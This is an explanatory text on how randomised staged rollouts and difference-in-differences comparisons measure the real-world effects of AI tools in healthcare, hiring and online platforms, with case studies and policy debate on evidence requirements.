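An audit can show how a hiring tool treats two groups of applicants, but not whether either group would have done better without the tool. A deployer can find that out most easily while the tool is spreading, because some sites have it and others don't. That period can be very short. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) describes an experiment in which, in January 2024, the Chinese online retailer Alibaba gave an AI assistant to about half of 5,940 new customer service agents, chosen at random. The experiment ended on February 19, and every agent got the assistant the next day. Alibaba could measure effects over four weeks, but it then had no comparison group for slower effects, such as whether agents who always had help learned less.

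### Staged rollouts

A deployer that can't equip all its sites at once has to put them in some order anyway. In a staged rollout, which researchers call a stepped-wedge trial, it picks the order at random, and the sites still waiting serve as the comparison. Suppose a health system gives 30 clinics a tool that checks doctors' decisions, ten clinics at a time:

| | Months 1–3 | Months 4–6 | Months 7–9 | Months 10–12 |
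|---|---|---|---|---|
| First ten clinics | Without | With | With | With |
| Second ten | Without | Without | With | With |
| Third ten | Without | Without | Without | With |

In months 4–6, errors at the first ten clinics fall from 10 percent of visits to 7 percent. At the 20 waiting clinics they fall from 10 to 9 percent. The estimated effect is the difference between the two changes:

(7 − 10) − (9 − 10) = −2 percentage points

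In a simple before-and-after comparison, the tool's effect would have appeared to be three points, but one of those points came from something that affected every clinic, such as a milder flu season.

Like any difference-in-differences estimate, this one assumes that errors at the first ten clinics would also have fallen by one point without the tool. Rolling out the tool in random order makes this true on average, although chance differences between small groups of clinics can still be large. If the health system had let the most eager clinics go first, the assumption would be doubtful, because those clinics might already have been improving faster.

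Spillovers also distort the comparison, by changing error rates at the waiting clinics. Some doctors may work at several clinics and bring better habits from those with the tool to those still waiting. If that explains half a point of the fall at the waiting clinics, errors without the tool would have fallen only to 9.5 percent, and the true effect is −2.5 points. Spillovers can also make a tool look better than it is. If the first clinics send their complicated patients to the waiting ones, errors at the waiting clinics will fall less than they otherwise would have.

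The usual remedy when people in a study affect one another is to randomise larger units, and *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends matching the unit to the pattern of those effects. To study job seekers who polish their applications with a chatbot, researchers could offer it to everyone in some randomly chosen towns and count how many people in each town find work. If the chatbot only moves jobs from one applicant to another in the same town, those towns will show no gain. But randomising 20 towns gives a much less precise answer than randomising 20,000 people individually.

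Clinics that already have the tool also make a poor comparison for those that switch later. Suppose the tool cuts errors by two points in its first three months and by three points in total once doctors have had practice. In months 7–9, errors fall by two points in the second ten clinics, which have just switched, and by one more point in the first ten. Comparing these groups makes it look as if the tool cut errors by only one point, half the true figure. The analyst should compare the second ten only with the third ten, which are still waiting for the tool. After month 9 every clinic has it, so this comparison is no longer possible.

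### A staged rollout in Wisconsin

UW Health, which runs hospitals and clinics in Wisconsin and Illinois, introduced an AI scribe in stages. According to *A Novel Playbook for Pragmatic Trial Operations*, it could not start all its clinicians at once, and it was buying the licences whether or not anyone studied the scribe's effects. *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026) reports that researchers randomly assigned 66 clinicians to start in week 1, 7 or 13 of a 24-week trial. UW Health and the US National Institutes of Health paid for the work, with no funding from the scribe's maker.

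The clinicians rated their own exhaustion and disengagement on a five-point scale. The scribe lowered the average by 0.44 points (95 percent confidence interval 0.25 to 0.62), according to Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial*. Professional fulfilment rose by 0.14 points (0.004 to 0.28). This rise was not statistically significant, even though the interval excludes zero, because the trial split the usual 5 percent allowance for false positives between its two main outcomes and fulfilment missed the 2.5 percent threshold. Work outside normal hours seemed to drop by half an hour a day, but when the researchers left out the most extreme 3 percent of observations, the drop shrank to about 11 minutes and was no longer significant.

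These clinicians had volunteered, knew whether they had the scribe and rated their own exhaustion, so enthusiasm may explain some of the gain. After week 12, everyone had the scribe, so the trial had no comparison group and provides little evidence about longer use. It also didn't test whether patients got healthier. Still, UW Health learned within about seven months whether the software relieved its staff. It then extended the scribe to about 800 clinicians, according to UW Health's *New research shows ambient AI measurably improves health care practitioner well-being*.

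Staged rollouts can also show that a tool has little effect. In *Improving In-person Interpreter Utilization in Complex Care*, Barwise, Strechen and colleagues (2026) tested an algorithm across 35 units of the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota. Among patients who preferred a language other than English, it identified those with the most complex needs so that staff could offer them an interpreter. Patients did not get an interpreter any sooner with the algorithm.

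### Fewer errors, but not clearly healthier patients

The value of a study built into deployment depends on the outcome it measures. Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, developed AI Consult, a tool that runs on GPT-4o. It reads a clinician's notes during a visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. From January to April 2025, Penda gave it to a random half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics.

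In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), outside doctors judged records from 5,666 of the visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. They found 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had it. In follow-up calls, 3.8 percent of these clinicians' patients said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3 percent of the other clinicians' patients, a difference that could be due to chance. OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

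A second trial at Penda, from April to July 2025, used patients' health as its main outcome. The Gates Foundation funded it, and OpenAI had no role in the design or analysis. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) counted treatment failures within 14 days, such as a return visit with the same symptoms or a missed diagnosis. Treatment failures occurred in 2.2 percent of patients whose clinician had the tool and 2.0 percent of other patients. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23 percent lower with the tool, but the plausible range ran from 45 percent lower to 8 percent higher.

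The adjustment reversed the direction of the result, probably because the two groups treated patients in different places. At the busiest clinic, 1,088 of 1,489 patients saw a clinician with the tool, and at another only 24 of 353 saw one without it. The first study had limited this problem by splitting each clinic's clinicians between the two groups.

The two studies are compatible. The second was designed to detect a halving of treatment failures, a very large effect. Its best estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more, so a modest benefit remains possible. The doctors in the first study also had to judge each visit from the clinician's notes, and a tool that prompts fuller notes can improve such ratings without improving care to the same degree. Reviewers in the second trial also gave higher ratings to the notes of clinicians who had the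 tool.

### When a company picks the order

Outside researchers can sometimes study a staged rollout that the company did not intend as an experiment. In autumn 2023, the petition website Change.org gave its AI writing tool to all users in the United States, Great Britain and Canada 11 weeks before Australians got it. Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes*, collected 1.5 million petitions to compare the countries. The tool made the median petition 54 words (49 percent) longer, and petitions became more alike. It brought no detectable benefit in the share of petitions that drew a comment within 30 days, which changed by −2.5 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval −6.4 to 1.3).

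Comparing whole countries also captures spillovers between petitions, which compete for the same readers. But Change.org did not choose Australia at random, which weakens the comparison. Corpus and colleagues checked that petitions in the four countries had followed parallel trends before the tool existed, and they got consistent results when they added New Zealand and India. Trends that were parallel before a launch can still diverge afterwards for other reasons, such as the national referendum Australia held in October 2023, two weeks into the 11-week period.

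### Trials that outlive a model

Evaluation lag is a problem even when a study begins on the first day of a rollout, because the study can take years to report. *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* describes a staged trial in four Korean hospitals. The trial finished recruiting patients in March 2026, and its researchers expect to submit the first results in 2027. The second Penda trial was accepted for publication more than two years after GPT-4o was first released.

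Researchers can reduce the damage by studying a service whose model can be replaced. AI Consult suits this approach because it consists mostly of written instructions to a general-purpose model, so Penda can easily switch to a better or cheaper model. Before the trial, the researchers would specify which outcomes count and when the model may change. They would then release results separately for each version.

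A change midway still has a price. If version 1 cuts errors by three points for six months and version 2 raises them by one point for the next six, the trial's average is a cut of one point, which describes neither version. Splitting the results avoids that mistake but loses precision. A trial with a margin of error of ±1 point overall has a margin of about ±1.4 for each half, because each half contains half the data. The margin for the difference between the versions is

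√(1.4² + 1.4²) ≈ 2 points

Even a clear difference between versions might not be due to the model, since a tool may help more in winter or once staff are used to it. To rule this out, researchers would have to run both versions at once and assign them at random, which is possible only if the provider keeps the old one available.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* instead recommends fixing the version for the whole study. The result is then clearly about one model, but that model may be out of use by the time the study ends. A deployer also may not be able to fix the version. UW Health's vendor could change the scribe without notice, so the researchers checked for sudden shifts in how clinicians used it and how long notes took, and found none. It can also be unclear which version a study tested. Agweyu and colleagues describe their model as the "May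 2025 release" of GPT-4o, but enrolment began on April 22, so either the model changed during the trial or the label is wrong.

For risk scores, an earlier trial can supply part of the evidence on a new model. Nercessian, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Data reuse enables cost-efficient randomized trials of medical AI models*, propose reusing old data on patients whom both the old and new scores flag. The new trial then recruits mainly patients whom only the new score flags. If c is the share of its flagged patients whom the old score also flagged, then

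effect of the new score = c × effect where both flag + (1 − c) × effect where only the new one flags

For two breast cancer models, c was 46.6 percent among the mammograms that the newer model ranked in the top 5 percent for risk. In simulated screening trials, the method cut recruitment by 46.6 percent and saved more than $2.8 million. With an older model that predicted breast density instead of cancer, c was only 2.5 percent, so almost nothing could be reused. Both trials must also enroll similar patients, give flagged patients the same care, and measure outcomes in the same way.

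This works because such a score affects patients only through the decision it triggers. Two chatbots rarely give identical advice, so it would be hard to say which old conversations would have ended the same way with a new model. A series of small trials may suit chatbots better. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026), a paper on an AI tutor for school science, argues that old results stay useful if researchers record which version each trial tested. They can then see whether the effect holds across versions.

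### Who gets the data, and who pays

Most of these studies needed a company or hospital to cooperate. Researchers without such a partner often have to use the statistics that AI companies publish. Anthropic and OpenAI release figures on the kinds of tasks people bring to their chatbots, but they pay for the analysis and decide what to count. Outsiders can link these figures to outcomes only for broad groups, such as occupations, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues did in the 2025 version of their payroll study. The figures can't show whether someone who asked about chest pain went to a hospital.

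An agreement can give researchers access to individual records. It can also deny the company a veto, as the pymetrics contract did. The data researchers can link depends on what their partner holds. Pymetrics had no records of job performance, but Penda had its patients' records and telephone numbers. The company, the deployer, a foundation or a government may fund the study. Whoever pays, a company that expects unfavorable results can decline to take part.

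The law can compel companies to give researchers data. Article 40 of the European Union's Digital Services Act lets approved researchers studying systemic risks, such as threats to public health, request internal data from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. A national regulator decides on each request. The platform can ask for changes to protect security or trade secrets, but it can't simply refuse. Researchers might learn what a platform recommended to teenagers, but they would need medical records from elsewhere to link that to the teenagers' health. They would also have to find their own funding. Article 40 doesn't cover the retail chain's hiring tool or Penda's AI Consult, because neither is a large online platform.

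In *Safe beyond sale*, Stein and Dunlop (2024) argue that regulators should require AI companies to open their systems to vetted researchers, and that governments should fund research on systems in use. They note that Britain's statistics office already receives anonymised payment data from card companies. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop add in *Position* that governments should link data on AI use to data on its impacts. A statistics office could, for instance, collect records of when employers adopted AI, which labour studies lack, and link them to the pay data it already holds. Taxpayers would pay for this. Stein and Dunlop warn that government scanning of people's chats would limit political freedom, but collecting adoption dates wouldn't require reading anyone's conversations.

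Privately funded tests avoid some of these difficulties. In *Real-World AI Evaluation*, Schwartz and Waters (2026) propose trials in which sponsors pay for large panels of people to try commercial AI systems on realistic tasks. Employers and hospitals don't have to share their records, but substitute tasks can't show what happened to anyone's job or health.

### Acting before the evidence is in

The evidence dilemma leaves governments to decide what to do while such studies are under way. They can wait, restrict a system until its makers show that it is safe, or write rules that force companies to produce evidence. A rough calculation shows how much the third option can be worth. Suppose a health authority thinks a tool has a 70 percent chance of preventing 1,000 errors a month across all its clinics, and a 30 percent chance of causing 2,000 extra ones. Over five years:

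| Policy | Expected errors prevented |
|---|---|
| Never allow the tool | 0 |
| Introduce it everywhere and never study it | 6,000 |
| Try it at a fifth of clinics for six months, then keep it only if it works | 37,920 |

The trial is worth so much because it lets the authority avoid five years of a harmful tool without giving up a useful one. But the figure holds only if six months is long enough to get the right answer and the authority can still withdraw the tool afterwards. If the harm takes ten years to appear, or the clinics can no longer manage without the tool, most of the advantage disappears.

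In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell argue that requiring a very high standard of proof before regulating leads governments to neglect risks that are hard to study. They also point out that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries called for more evidence to delay regulation. They propose that regulation should first help people identify and study the risks, and they list 15 goals for doing so. The comparison with tobacco has limits, since tobacco companies hid evidence of harm that they already had. AI companies do keep useful records to themselves, but nobody seems to have a hidden estimate of AI's total effect on society.

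*Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, which Bommasani and another group of colleagues published in Science in 2025, puts more weight on basing rules on evidence. It also calls for policies that generate evidence, including more disclosure by companies and legal protection for outsiders who test their systems in good faith. The two papers therefore agree on much of what governments should do first, but how far governments should restrict AI in the meantime remains in dispute.

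The case against early restrictions is strong where a system may already be helping people. Korom and colleagues estimate that AI Consult would prevent diagnostic errors in 22,000 visits a year at Penda alone. If they are right, a rule that delayed the tool by two years would have allowed errors in 44,000 visits. The second trial raises doubts about how much patients would have gained, but researchers could run it only because Penda was free to use the tool. Early rules can also require a poor measure, such as the median-score comparison in New York City's audits. Compliance costs also burden small companies most, which can leave large ones with less competition.

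Rules that require evidence also impose burdens, though these can be small. The monitoring duty in the EU's AI Act doesn't require a comparison group. Legislators could ask large deployers in fields such as health and hiring to randomise the order of any rollout they already plan to carry out in stages. Holding a tool back from some sites is easier to defend when the deployer can't supply them all at once. A small single-site clinic couldn't take part alone, so several would have to join a shared study. Someone other than the provider should also choose which outcome to measure, since a provider may prefer one that its tool easily improves, such as the quality of notes.

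The case for precaution is strongest where a trial would be too dangerous or its results would come too late. If a health authority chooses poor note-taking software, it can reverse the decision, and patients lose little in the meantime. But it would be unethical to test on patients whether an unsupervised system occasionally prescribes a fatal dose, and such an error is rare enough that the first ten clinics might see no cases.
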